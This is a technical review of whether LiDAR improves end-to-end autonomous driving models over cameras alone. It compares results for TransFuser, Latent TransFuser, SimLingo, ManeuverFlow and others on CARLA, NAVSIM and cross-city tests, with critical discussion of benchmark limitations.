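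The new weather contributed little to the gap between the two models. On new-town routes with several turns, they succeeded in 33% and 68% of runs in familiar weather, almost the same as in new weather. The benefit therefore came mainly on new roads, though the differences between the sensors gave little reason to expect a benefit there. This may be because a small camera network trained in a single town learns the look of that town's buildings and road surfaces, while the distances to kerbs and walls follow much the same pattern in the next town.

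Eraqi and colleagues claim a 52% improvement in generalisation, which matches the rise in success rate from 42% to 64% on the hardest task. However, the 42% is the published result of an older camera-based model that learned from a human driver. Their own camera-based model had a success rate of 30%, less than half of the 64%.

### How TransFuser combines the sensors

Prakash, Chitta and Geiger (2021) introduced TransFuser in *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* with the example of a junction where a car approaches from the left. The car appears in the LiDAR data but is outside the camera's view, and the traffic light appears only in the camera image. To cross safely, a model has to relate the car to the traffic light, even though they are many metres apart.

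The improved 2022 version works in these steps:

1. One network processes a 132-degree image from three front cameras. A second network processes the LiDAR points in a bird's-eye-view grid that extends 32 metres ahead of the car.
2. At four stages, the software reduces the image features to 22 × 5 patches and the LiDAR features to 8 × 8 patches, or 174 in all. Each LiDAR patch covers a square with sides of 4 metres.
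3. Every patch produces a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The network compares each patch's query with all 174 keys and uses the matches to decide how much of each value that patch receives. In matrix form, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the length of a key.
4. The network adds the results back to the features of both sensors, which continue to the next stage.
5. After the last stage, it sums the two sets of features and predicts four waypoints for a conventional controller to follow.

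This mechanism, called attention, lets an image patch showing a red light affect a LiDAR patch on the far side of the junction. Chitta and colleagues compared it with two simpler fusion designs. Late fusion processes each sensor separately and adds the features at the end. Geometric fusion exchanges features only between a grid cell and the image pixels that show the same place.

Latent TransFuser, the camera-based version, replaces the two LiDAR channels with a fixed pattern of numbers that run from −1 to 1, from side to side and from front to back across the grid. The pattern encodes only each cell's position, so the top-down network has to get its information about the scene from the cameras. As in TransFuser, its training includes drawing a map and locating vehicles on the grid.

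TransFuser and Latent TransFuser have the same network design and training data, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but they also differ in one rule outside the network. If the car has stood still for 55 seconds, the software makes it creep forward unless something is directly ahead. TransFuser checks for obstacles with LiDAR, while Latent TransFuser relies on the vehicles it has detected with its cameras.

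### Results on the 100 secret routes

| Model | Input | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Cameras and LiDAR | 61.18 | 86.69% | 0.71 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 45.20 | 66.31% | 0.72 |
| Geometric fusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 41.70 | 87.85% | 0.47 |
| Late fusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 26.07 | 64.67% | 0.47 |

TransFuser scored 35% higher than Latent TransFuser, almost entirely because it covered 31% more of the routes. Their infraction scores were almost identical. None of these models used LiDAR alone.

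The source of TransFuser's lead differed between a preliminary test and the final results in the table. In the preliminary test, on the same secret routes, a single Latent TransFuser network covered 86.67% of the distance, as much as TransFuser, but its infraction score was only 0.51. Its driving score was 42.36, close to its final score of 45.20. A car that gets further has more opportunities to crash, so quite different behaviour can produce similar driving scores.

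On Longest6, TransFuser outscored Latent TransFuser, which has no LiDAR, because it committed fewer infractions. It had a better infraction score (0.50 against 0.38) and a higher driving score (47.3 against 37.3), although Latent TransFuser completed slightly more of the routes (95% against 93%). LiDAR reduced collisions with vehicles from 3.66 to 2.45 per kilometre and collisions with fixed objects from 0.18 to 0.07. It did not reduce red-light violations, which were 0.13 per kilometre without LiDAR and 0.16 with it. We would expect this pattern if LiDAR mainly helps the model judge distance.

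The 16-point lead on the secret routes also depends on ensembling. Both models in the table combine the outputs of three separately trained networks. A single TransFuser network scored 50.57, about 8 points ahead of a single Latent TransFuser network.

Even that smaller lead disappeared when Chitta and colleagues added a safety rule that stopped the car whenever LiDAR points appeared in a small box in front of it. With this rule, the single Latent TransFuser scored 47.05 on the secret routes and TransFuser scored 41.93. Latent TransFuser's network still used only camera images, although the car now used LiDAR to brake. A basic LiDAR brake may therefore provide much of the benefit of feeding LiDAR data into the network.

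Results on Longest6 under the same rule support this. Three separately trained TransFusers averaged 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7, compared with 50.0, 50.5 and 49.7 for Latent TransFuser. Chance variation was large, since one trained TransFuser scored from 44 to 59 in repeats of the same test.

### When adding LiDAR makes a model worse

Late fusion scored 19 points lower than Latent TransFuser on the secret routes, even though it had LiDAR as well as cameras. Chitta and colleagues suggest that, because it lacked attention across the whole scene, it drove toward the goal without responding to obstacles.

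This does not show that the LiDAR data itself did harm, because late fusion also lacks Latent TransFuser's attention layers. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for TransFuser* that replacing those layers with a simpler network cut Latent TransFuser's Longest6 score from about 50 to 38.7, so attention evidently helps even without LiDAR.

Other design choices also mattered more than LiDAR. The original 2021 TransFuser, which already used both sensors, scored 16.93 on the leaderboard. The 2022 version scored 61.18 after its developers improved the automated expert, widened the camera view, chose a stronger image network and added side tasks to the training. Extending the LiDAR grid from 32 to 64 metres ahead did not help on Longest6, but narrowing the camera view to 90 degrees lowered the score from between 49 and 57 to 42.

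### SimLingo and the second leaderboard

Leaderboard 2.0 added harder situations, such as construction sites and car doors opening into the road, and spaced the navigation points up to 200 metres apart instead of 50. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the driving score of TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, fell from 66.32 on the first leaderboard to 0.58 on the second without retraining. The driving task changed as well as the roads, so the fall does not measure how badly the model handles new streets.

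SimLingo-BASE, a camera-based model, won the 2024 challenge on the new leaderboard. It is a light version of SimLingo, a driving model that is built on a vision-language model and can also answer questions about the scene. SimLingo-BASE scored 6.87, compared with 5.18 for a retrained TransFuser++ with cameras and LiDAR. It covered more of the routes (18% against 11%) but had a slightly worse infraction score (0.42 against 0.48).

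Renz and colleagues achieved the winning score partly by making the car stop after a set distance, because completing more of a route could lower the driving score. They are open about this, but it makes the 1.7-point lead hard to interpret as better driving.

Pretraining had a much larger effect than the difference between the two models' sensors. SimLingo-BASE had a driving score of 6.87 with an image network pretrained on a large number of captioned pictures, but only 0.45 with the same kind of network trained from scratch. A smaller network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, reached 2.71. All three versions had the same amount of driving training, so the network trained from scratch might have narrowed the gap with more.

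SimLingo and TransFuser++ are also close on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres each. SimLingo scored 85.1 and completed 67.2% of the routes without an infraction, while TransFuser++ scored 83.5 and completed 67.3%. Another camera-based model, HiP-AD, scored slightly higher than both, at 86.8. But on the 2-kilometre routes of Longest6 v2, where mistakes have more time to build up, HiP-AD scored only 7, against 22 for SimLingo and 23 for TransFuser++.

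### One network with different sensors

By December 2025, TransFuser v6 led all of these models. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained this same network design with several sets of sensors. The results below are averages over three training runs, with cameras covering 360° around the car.

| Sensors | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive routes without infractions | Longest6 v2 driving score |
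|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 2.0 | 43 ± 1 |
| Cameras and LiDAR | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6% ± 0.0 | 52 ± 7 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 85.3% ± 0.9 | 52 ± 1 |
| Cameras, LiDAR and radar | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 84.3% ± 2.1 | 54 ± 5 |

On Bench2Drive, LiDAR cut the share of failed routes from 20.5% to 14.4%, and the gain is too consistent to be due to chance. The 9-point gain on the longer routes is less certain because the three LiDAR runs varied widely.

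Radar helped as much as LiDAR did, and adding both was hardly better than adding one. The simulated car had four radar units, each returning only 75 detections at a time, so the model did not need LiDAR's detailed view of shapes to improve. Without either sensor, the model probably lacked a direct measurement of other vehicles' positions or speeds.

The camera-based version also beat the older TransFuser++ with LiDAR, scoring 43 to its 23 on Longest6 v2. Much of this progress came from giving the model a better expert to copy. CARLA models usually copy an automated expert that knows the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the model learns from an example in which it can't see any reason to brake.

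Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to what the model's cameras could show and made it drive more cautiously when visibility was poor. Retraining TransFuser++ on the new expert's drives, with the same network, sensors and amount of data, raised its Longest6 v2 score from 22.5 to 34.1. That gain is at least as large as the one from LiDAR.

The new expert may also make LiDAR look less useful than it is. The expert ignores road users that a camera could not detect in the dark or in bad weather, even if they are within LiDAR range. A fusion model that copies this expert therefore gets little training in reacting to pedestrians who appear only in its LiDAR data.

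All the towns in the Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 tests were in the training data. To test the model in an unseen town, Nguyen and colleagues withheld Town13 from training and ran 20 routes there, averaging 12.4 kilometres. The ordinary driving score is misleading on routes this long, so they adjusted the infraction score for distance.

TransFuser v6, with cameras, LiDAR and radar, scored 4.04 in the withheld town, compared with 14.65 for a version trained there. Route completion fell from 72% to 40%, while the average infraction score stayed about the same. No camera-based version was tested this way, so it is unclear whether LiDAR and radar reduced the drop. PDM-Lite, the older automated expert from which Nguyen and colleagues developed theirs, scored 58.5, so the town itself was drivable.

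### Two models in towns without traffic

Two studies tested models in several unfamiliar towns. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a model that used LiDAR by trial and error in Town05 alone. It succeeded in 99% of test runs there and in 68% to 98% of runs in seven other towns. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained a camera-based model in Town05 and Town06 and tested it in Town03 and Town04. The two studies' success rates are hard to compare because the tasks were very different.

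| | Saleem and Kim | Khanzada and Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| View of the surroundings | LiDAR, reduced to 64 distances | One front camera |
| Route information | Next ten waypoints and the car's offset from the route | None |
| Traffic-light state | Supplied by the simulator | Not supplied |
| Test routes | Random, 100–150 metres | Six fixed routes per town |
| Success in Town03 | 94% | 36.6% |
| Success in Town04 | 68% | 85.6% |

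Both studies used empty roads and a single kind of weather. A model without route information has to guess which way to turn at a junction, so it may have a low success rate even if it recognises the road. The two studies differ on which town is harder, which suggests that the choice of routes and the extra inputs strongly affected the results.

Saleem and Kim point out that CORAL's success is not evidence for LiDAR. When they retrained the model without LiDAR data, it succeeded in 98 of 100 runs in Town05, compared with 99 with LiDAR. There was no traffic and the planned route followed clear road, so the waypoints were enough to steer by. In the training town, CORAL reached the goal in all of the longest runs, while two camera-based models reached it in 5% and 10%. This lead therefore has other causes. Only CORAL received the traffic-light state, and only its training rewarded staying on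 the planned route.

Saleem and Kim did not repeat the no-LiDAR test in the new towns. LiDAR could have been more useful there, since 25% of the runs in Town04 ended in a collision with a fixed object. The model also ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met across the eight towns, even though it received their colour from the simulator.

Khanzada and Kwon's study is more informative about why camera-based models fail in new towns. They started from DreamerV3, a method in which a model learns to predict what will happen next and practises driving in those predictions. Standard DreamerV3 succeeded in 5.3% of runs in Town03 and 33.4% in Town04.

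Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images raised those figures to 29.5% and 80.0%. The lighting was the same in every town, so the standard model had probably relied on visual details specific to its training towns. The best version reached 36.6% and 85.6% with unaltered training images. It learned to predict the content of future views and to discard features that revealed which training town it was in.

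Randomly altering training images can apparently fix part of the weakness that LiDAR seemed to compensate for in 2020. It probably can't fully replace LiDAR, because Eraqi and colleagues also varied the brightness and sharpness of their training images, and LiDAR still doubled their model's success rate on routes with several turns in a new town.

### What the simulator leaves out

TransFuser's simulated LiDAR uses ray casting, which extends a straight line from the sensor in each beam's direction and records where it first meets a surface. A real laser pulse can also scatter off raindrops, reflect away from a wet road or pass through a window. Ray casting reproduces these effects only if programmers model them separately. If simulated rain spoils the camera images but leaves the LiDAR distances almost perfect, the test will exaggerate LiDAR's advantage in bad weather. Chitta and colleagues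 acknowledge that real sensor data can have more challenging noise.

The simulated LiDAR also lacks the distortion that a car's movement causes in a real sweep. In TransFuser's simulator, the whole front half of the sweep arrives in one time step, during which the simulated world does not move. A model trained on these undistorted scans may have trouble with scans from a real car at speed.

Longest6 can't separate the effects of darkness and rain from those of the roads. It has six kinds of weather and six times of day, and each of the 36 combinations occurs on only one route. Hard rain at night, for example, occurs only on one route, in Town04. If a model does badly there, the cause could be the rain, the darkness or the junctions. Testing every route in every condition would separate these effects, and would be easy to do in a simulator, although it would take 36 times as long.

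CARLA also makes learning easier for camera-based models. During training, the simulator supplies the exact depth and object type for every pixel, and both versions of TransFuser learn to predict them. Real recordings often lack labels of this quality. TransFuser scored 44.3 on Longest6 when trained without any of its side tasks, compared with 49.5 to 56.7 with them. Latent TransFuser may depend more on the depth labels because it has no LiDAR to measure distance.

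CARLA also gives slow models an unrealistic advantage, because by default it pauses the simulation until the model has chosen its next action. The three-network TransFuser ensemble takes about 60 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, during which a real car travelling at 72 km/h would move 1.2 metres. Renz and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models such as SimLingo would add further delay on a real car, but SimLingo's CARLA scores include no penalty for this delay.

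## Recorded city driving: the NAVSIM benchmark and cities withheld from training

The NAVSIM benchmark tests models on recordings of real city traffic, made by cars with eight cameras and five LiDAR sensors, whereas CARLA simulates its towns, cameras and LiDAR. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) found almost no difference in performance between TransFuser, which uses cameras and LiDAR, and its camera-only version, Latent TransFuser.

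In later models too, adding LiDAR to an otherwise unchanged design has usually raised the NAVSIM score by only about half a point out of 100. But those models were tested in the same cities where they had trained. In cities withheld from training, LiDAR has affected performance more, sometimes for the worse.

### How NAVSIM scores a planned path

Each test scene works like this:

1. The model receives real sensor data from one moment and, optionally, the 1.5 seconds before it. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, straight on or right.
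2. It plans a path for the next four seconds. It gets no further data and can't change the plan.
3. A simple simulation moves the car along this path on a top-down map, in steps of a tenth of a second. All other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.
4. The software checks the simulated drive for collisions and other faults.

In NAVSIM, the planned path never affects what the model sees next or how other traffic moves, although some papers call the benchmark a closed-loop test. If the model brakes harder than the human driver did, the car behind keeps going and may run into it, so the benchmark doesn't count some collisions from behind.

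The main score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with an estimate of how far it could safely have driven.
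- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision at its current speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on how hard and how abruptly the car accelerates and brakes.

A car that makes 80% of the possible progress without faults scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.92. If it follows another car too closely, its score falls to 0.50. If it leaves the road, it scores 0. The benchmark averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes, and papers usually give the result out of 100.

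Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. Keeping a constant speed and direction scored a PDMS of 79 on the full recordings, so Dauner and colleagues removed the scenes where this was good enough. On the remaining scenes it scores 20.6, while the human drivers score 94.8. A network that receives only the car's motion and the route instruction scores 65.6, about 18 points less than the models that use camera or LiDAR data. PDMS therefore rewards a model for using its sensors, unlike the nuScenes path error.

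Dauner and colleagues also compared PDMS with closed-loop scores for 151 planners and found that it predicted those scores better than a score based on distance from the human's path did. The comparison supports PDMS as a measure of planning, but it couldn't test whether PDMS ranks sensors correctly, because the planners received the exact positions of all road users instead of sensor data.

### TransFuser with and without LiDAR

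In the original comparison, TransFuser scored 84.0 and Latent TransFuser scored 83.8. Averaged over three training runs each, they scored 83.9 ± 0.4 and 83.5 ± 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Dauner and colleagues suspect that the wide front view gives a model most of the information it needs to score well. Since the benchmark ignores some collisions from behind, a model that can't see behind the car loses little of its score. Their result for PARA-Drive fits this explanation. That camera-based model sees all around the car, and it also scored 84.0, even though it trained on 80 graphics processors for three days and TransFuser trained on one for one day.

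Narrowing the camera view had a larger effect than removing LiDAR. With a single front camera covering 60 degrees instead of the usual 140, TransFuser's score fell to 80.3. Widening the view to 240 degrees made no clear difference.

TransFuser's LiDAR grid extends 32 metres in each direction, which a car at 29 km/h covers in four seconds. At higher speeds, the planned path can run past the end of the grid. But extending the grid to 64 metres ahead gave a score of 84.3, within the range of the ordinary training runs. Shrinking it to 16 metres gave 79.1, well below the version with no LiDAR. Dauner and colleagues suspect that the grid's size affects the side tasks, such as drawing a map, which the model performs on the same grid during training.

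### Why the tie does not contradict CARLA

On CARLA's Longest6 routes, TransFuser scored 10 points more than Latent TransFuser and had a third fewer collisions with vehicles. A reduction of that size would be hard to detect on NAVSIM, where Latent TransFuser lost only 2.6 points out of 100 on the collision part of the score. Cutting that loss by a third would raise its PDMS by about 0.7 points, which is less than the 1.1-point spread across TransFuser's three training runs (83.3 to 84.4).

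In CARLA, each collision lowers the score for the whole route. A NAVSIM scene lasts four seconds, and the next starts from a position a human driver chose, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* also criticises this limitation. If LiDAR mainly helps a car that has drifted out of position or misjudged a gap a few seconds earlier, PDMS will miss much of the benefit.

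Longest6 also has dense traffic that reacts to the car. The CARLA result was sensitive to small changes, since a simple LiDAR braking rule removed TransFuser's lead on the secret routes. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither measures how much LiDAR helps in general.

### The same model with different sensors

Two more recent papers also trained one design with and without LiDAR. *ManeuverFlow* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a planner on top of TransFuser and Latent TransFuser. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (Zhang, Zhao and Laganière, 2026) used DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled images. The EPDMS scores in the table come from NAVSIM v2, which extends PDMS with further checks, including whether the car obeys traffic lights and drives in the correct direction.

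| Design | Score | Cameras | Cameras and LiDAR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | PDMS | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 83.9 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ManeuverFlow | PDMS | 89.98 ± 0.06 | 90.58 ± 0.05 | 0.6 |
| ManeuverFlow | EPDMS | 89.70 ± 0.06 | 90.14 ± 0.04 | 0.4 |
| DINOv2 planner, all image patches | EPDMS | 85.5 | 85.9 | 0.4 |

The gain from LiDAR for ManeuverFlow is very small, but it is several times the variation between training runs, so it is too consistent to be due to chance. ManeuverFlow generates 64 possible paths, predicts how the scene will develop, estimates each path's PDMS components and improves some of the paths before choosing one. These planning steps raised the TransFuser version's score from 84.0 to 90.6, about eleven times as much as LiDAR added.

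The remaining gap to human drivers also seems to depend largely on how the model chooses among the paths it generates. When Wei and colleagues used the benchmark's own scores to pick the best of 64 generated paths in each scene, the average score was 94.25, close to the human score of 94.8. The model therefore often generates a better path than the one it selects. Better sensor data could help it choose, but in this design LiDAR improved the final score by only 0.6 points.

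ManeuverFlow's collision score was slightly worse with LiDAR than without it on both versions of the benchmark (98.42 against 98.49, and 98.38 against 98.61). The gain from LiDAR came partly from progress, which was higher on both versions. On Longest6, by contrast, LiDAR reduced collisions without increasing route completion. On NAVSIM, the planner may have used its better view of the surroundings to drive further instead of leaving more room, since PDMS rewards both.

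### LiDAR as a guide to the image

Zhang, Zhao and Laganière found a much larger gain when they used LiDAR to choose which parts of the camera images to process. NAVSIM's eight cameras give their model 4,608 image patches per frame, and many show only sky or buildings. The software projects the LiDAR points onto the images and prioritizes patches with obstacles or nearby road surface. The image network then processes only a quarter of the patches.

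This raised EPDMS from 85.9 to 88.9, while using a random quarter of the patches gave 85.2. Zhang, Zhao and Laganière argue that the planner otherwise spreads its attention too thinly. In their nuScenes data, a vehicle typically covers three patches out of thousands.

On nuScenes, adding a separate network for LiDAR features to this selective model raised its path error from 0.520 to 0.569 metres. Results from the usual way of combining the sensors may therefore understate what LiDAR can contribute.

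However, the three-point gain may not require LiDAR. Every version that processed a quarter of the patches, including the random one, also received the patches' three-dimensional positions from LiDAR. A camera-based model might select patches almost as well using distances estimated by a pretrained network, but the researchers didn't test one. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

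### Camera-based models on the leaderboard

Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a PDMS of 87.8 for PRIX, a small camera-based model, close to the 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and LiDAR. The two models have the same type of image network and similar planners. The planners start from a set of typical paths with random noise added and remove the noise to produce a path that suits the scene.

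The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LiDAR, because PRIX also has a new module that lets distant parts of the image influence one another. PRIX scored 76.4 without this module. It scored 70.4 when trained on the planned path alone, without side tasks such as finding vehicles. Each of these choices affected the score by far more than the 0.3 points between PRIX and DiffusionDrive. PRIX was also faster, processing 57 frames per second to DiffusionDrive's 45 on the same graphics card.

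Wozniak and colleagues still consider LiDAR important for robustness. PRIX also depends on a fixed camera arrangement and would need retraining for each new one.

ManeuverFlow, using both cameras and LiDAR, had the highest score in Wei and colleagues' comparison on NAVSIM v2, at 90.1. Its camera-based version came second with 89.7, followed by MeanFuser, another camera-based model, with 89.5. Rankings across papers are less reliable. Wei and colleagues list DiffusionDrive's EPDMS as 88.3, while Zhang, Zhao and Laganière list it as 85.2. This 3.1-point difference is larger than any gain from LiDAR in the table above, so only comparisons within one paper can show gains as small as LiDAR's.

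The best models also have little room left to improve on the ordinary NAVSIM test. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* calls the test largely saturated and prefers navhard, a harder set of NAVSIM v2 scenes. Navhard has two stages and uses new camera views rendered from positions off the human driver's path, so it better exposes a model that can drive only from a good starting position. A fair comparison with a fusion model would need equally realistic LiDAR scans from the same shifted positions.

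The closed-loop simulator WorldEngine reconstructs 288 risky scenes from NAVSIM recordings. It renders camera images but no LiDAR, so Wei and colleagues could test only the camera-based version of ManeuverFlow there. That version completed about 88% of the scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Whether LiDAR would have prevented some of the failures is unknown.

### One city for training, three for testing

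NAVSIM's recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and its standard training set includes all four. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models in one city and tested them in the other three without adaptation.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether self-supervised pretraining helps. Self-supervised image networks learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image, whereas supervised ones learn from pictures that people have labelled. The researchers used three self-supervised methods: I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE. Some of the networks learned from general pictures and others from nuScenes driving recordings.

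They also varied the sensor by training both TransFuser and Latent TransFuser with every image network. They analysed this comparison only briefly, but their full results include the scores needed to make it. The table gives the average PDMS in the three unfamiliar cities, first with cameras alone and then with cameras and LiDAR. The self-supervised columns average six versions trained on general pictures and twelve trained on nuScenes.

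| Training city | Training data | Supervised | Self-supervised, general pictures | Self-supervised, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 hours | 52.1 / 55.8 | 54.3 / 56.0 | 54.0 / 55.1 |
| Boston | 12.1 hours | 54.0 / 56.8 | 56.4 / 55.8 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 hours | 56.8 / 55.7 | 55.3 / 59.0 | 58.2 / 55.7 |
| Singapore | 5.8 hours | 48.1 / 48.9 | 48.5 / 40.5 | 46.8 / 33.1 |

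With supervised networks, LiDAR seems to help slightly more in unfamiliar cities than in familiar ones. When all four cities were in the training data, the two models scored almost the same, 79.0 without LiDAR and 79.2 with it. In unfamiliar cities, the model with LiDAR scored 1.5 points higher on average and did better in 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test city. The 2020 CARLA study also found that LiDAR helped more in a new town, but the difference there was far larger.

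The fusion model's lead could also be due to chance, because every result comes from a single training run. The gap varied widely, from 7.4 points ahead when the models were trained in Boston and tested in Las Vegas to 2.7 points behind when they were trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Boston. When the supervised models were trained in all four cities, their overall scores were the same, but in Singapore the camera-based model scored 67.2 and the fusion model 59.9. Singapore has only about an hour of test recordings, so its scores are likely to be especially noisy.

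The cities differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. The fusion model trained in Pittsburgh scored 68.8 in Las Vegas, a city withheld from its training, but only 52.9 in Pittsburgh. A low score in a new city therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The amount of training data also varied more than twelvefold between cities, so the training cities are hard to compare with one another. Comparing the two sensors within a row avoids both problems.

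### Does pretraining replace LiDAR?

Pretraining should narrow the gap between camera-based and fusion models if it helps camera-based models infer the geometry that LiDAR would otherwise supply. The results for the three US training cities partly support this. Fusion models led by an average of 1.8 points with supervised networks and 1.6 points with self-supervised networks trained on general images. With networks trained on nuScenes, camera-based models led by 0.8 points.

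Pretraining on road scenes raised the camera-based models' scores by 1.8 points and lowered the fusion models' scores by 0.7, which appears to have removed LiDAR's small advantage.

These image networks had already been pretrained on nuScenes images from Boston and Singapore, though not to drive there. This can't be the whole explanation, because nuScenes pretraining still raised the average by 1.4 points for camera-based models trained in a US city and tested in Las Vegas or Pittsburgh. This modest gain may partly reflect differences in network design, since the supervised network was a ResNet and the self-supervised ones were vision transformers.

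The results for models trained in Singapore are much stranger. Self-supervised pretraining barely changed the camera-based models' scores in the US cities, but it lowered the fusion models' average there from 48.9 to 35.5. In Singapore, the pretrained camera-based models averaged 48.8 and the pretrained fusion models 47.2. The fusion models had therefore learned to drive in Singapore about as well, but much of what they learned did not carry over to the US cities.

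Naeinian and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from Singapore to the small amount of training data and its left-hand traffic. Both apply equally to the camera-based models, so they don't explain the difference between those models and the fusion models. The fusion models may have linked their steering to the layout of Singapore's streets in the LiDAR data, where traffic and road edges are on the opposite sides from those in the US. Training could also be the problem, since the LiDAR half still used a supervised ResNet while the image half changed, and the two may have worked badly together. Repeating these runs with different random seeds would show whether the failure recurs.

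Naeinian and colleagues emphasise the benefits of pretraining, noting that for every training city, at least two self-supervised versions of Latent TransFuser beat the supervised one. With 18 versions and one run of each, some would probably beat it by chance. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that self-supervised pretraining improves end-to-end driving. Naeinian and colleagues are more cautious in their revised abstract of June 2026, where they claim an improvement only in "several" single-city settings.

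Pretraining has had larger effects in cities included in the models' training data. In the experiments by Zhang, Tian and colleagues described earlier, it raised the NAVSIM scores of camera-based planners at least nine times as much as LiDAR raised ManeuverFlow's. The experiments did not include matching fusion models, so they show that pretraining is valuable but not whether it makes LiDAR unnecessary.

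### The open-loop result from Boston to Singapore

The cross-city study's most striking results come from camera-only tests on nuScenes. Naeinian and colleagues trained a planner called LAW in Boston and measured the average distance between its path and the human driver's. With a supervised image network, this error rose from 0.60 metres in Boston to 5.86 metres in Singapore, and the collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. With an I-JEPA network pretrained on nuScenes, the error in Singapore was 0.95 metres.

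This comparison should be treated cautiously, partly because the pretraining recordings included Singapore. In the reverse direction, after driving training in Singapore, the same I-JEPA network also had an error of 3.50 metres in Boston, compared with 1.11 metres for the supervised network.

The study's summary measure, which divides the error in the new city by the error in the training city, can also be misleading. A model that is 4 metres off in both cities gets a ratio of 1, the same as a model that drives well in both. For several models, the supplementary results list the same errors in Boston and Singapore to two decimal places, which is very unlikely and suggests a copying mistake.

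SparseDrive's error only about doubled between the same cities, so a tenfold increase is not typical of camera-based models. SparseDrive's collision rate rose more sharply, from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore.

### Other cross-city tests use only cameras

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* also let SparseDrive adapt while it processed the Singapore recordings. In the One-North district, this cut the path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In Holland Village, the path error fell only from 1.32 to 1.25 metres. A camera-based model can therefore recover some of the accuracy it loses in a new city without adding LiDAR, though the adapted result is no longer zero-shot.

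*RoCA* describes another way to help camera-based models in new places. It stores a set of typical driving situations, each with a matching path, and compares a new scene with them:

p = w + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

Here *e* describes the current scene, *B* contains the stored situations, and κ measures how similar they are. *W* contains each stored path's difference from *w*, the group's average path. A scene that closely resembles one stored left turn therefore gets a path close to that turn. The method, a Gaussian process, also estimates its uncertainty, which helps engineers choose which recordings from a new city to label.

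RoCA uses these predictions to train an ordinary driving model, so they add no computation during driving. For a model trained in the CARLA simulator and tested zero-shot on nuScenes, RoCA reduced the path error from 0.98 to 0.68 metres. *RoCA* also reports an error of 0.49 metres in Singapore for a model first trained in Boston, compared with 0.55 metres with ordinary retraining. Both models had also been trained on labelled data from Singapore, so this result isn't zero-shot.

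*CityGen* goes in the other direction, training models on Singapore and testing them on Boston. It pretrains the models on synthetic images before training them on real Singapore recordings. Its benchmark also includes a model trained on both cities as a control. If that model drives well in Boston and the Singapore-only model doesn't, the difference is due to unfamiliarity with Boston rather than how hard the city is to drive in.

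*Dash2Sim* (2026) covers more places, with dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 cities. Training a planner on data from Los Angeles alone improved its predicted paths in most test cities, including unseen ones, and training on data from all the cities improved them in every test city. This suggests that some of what a camera-based model learns about roadworks in one city can carry over to others. The result is open-loop, so it doesn't show how well the car would drive through roadworks.

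None of these four studies varied the sensor. *DriveZero*, which tests a four-camera planner zero-shot on scenes reconstructed from four other datasets, uses no LiDAR either. Of these cross-city tests, only Naeinian and colleagues' comparison includes LiDAR, and it adds LiDAR to cameras, so none of them shows how a LiDAR-only model would drive in an unfamiliar city.

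## Changed sensors: new mounting positions, fog, rain, glare and failure

A driving model can also fail on a familiar road because its sensors have changed. The same model may have to work in a small car and a van, with a newer LiDAR, or behind a wet and dirty windscreen. Most experiments on these changes are from 2024 or later, and hardly any test cameras and LiDAR in the same way.

These studies show fairly clearly that a model trained with one sensor position, or only on clean images, can fail badly when the position or image quality changes, and that more varied training often recovers much of the lost performance. They provide much less evidence on whether cameras or LiDAR tolerate change better.

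### Moving cameras and LiDAR in CARLA

In *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024) tested TransFuser in the CARLA simulator with four layouts of three front cameras and a LiDAR. CARLA's traffic differs from run to run, so they recorded all four layouts in a single run. Every version of the model therefore learned from the same drives, seen from different positions.

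Sensors close to and above the rear-view mirror gave better driving scores than sensors at the centre of the roof or at the very high baseline position, which would be impractical on a real car. Every measure of driving got worse when the test layout differed from the training layout.

Training on a mixture of layouts recovered much of the infraction score, the only score for which Stelzer and colleagues claim a significant recovery. Mixed training may therefore have made the car safer without getting it further along its routes.

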